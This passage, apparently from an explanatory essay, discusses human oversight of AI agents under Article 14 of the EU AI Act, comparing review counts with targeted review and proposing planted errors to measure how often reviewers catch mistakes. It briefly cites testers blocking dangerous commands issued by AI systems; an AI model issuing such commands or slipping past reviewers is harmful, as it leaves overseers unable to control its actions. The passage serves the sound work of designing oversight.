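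The duty does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that adds refunds to a billing system would probably not qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for agents, because companies build them to work largely without people.

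A company under this duty will need to show that its oversight works, and the easiest evidence to produce is the number of decisions people reviewed. Suppose two companies each use AI to make 10,000 decisions, and each company's AI gets 100 wrong. Staff at the first company review all 10,000 and catch 14% of the errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. Staff at the second review only the 2,000 riskiest decisions, which contain 50 of the errors, and have time to catch 60% of those, or 30 errors.

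| | First company | Second company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions reviewed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 14 | 30 |

The first company has five times as many reviews but catches fewer than half as many errors. If a regulator judged the companies by their number of reviews, it would show the same metric fixation as the first company. It would prefer that company and give the second a reason to copy it.

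Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what overseers are able to do, and a count of reviews is no evidence that anyone could interpret an output or notice an anomaly. But the Act leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, and auditors can check a count far more easily than they can assess an overseer's ability. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some organizations include people in automated systems only as a formality, without giving them any real chance to use their judgment. They want companies to document how their supervision works and make a substantive case that it achieves its purpose. Nobody can say how strictly regulators will read Article 14 until they begin to enforce it.

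Planted errors would give regulators a more direct measure of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers caught 15 of 20, their estimated detection rate would be 75%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Companies could game this measure too, by planting errors that are easy to spot, so a regulator would need to choose the errors, or at least inspect them, before relying on the score.
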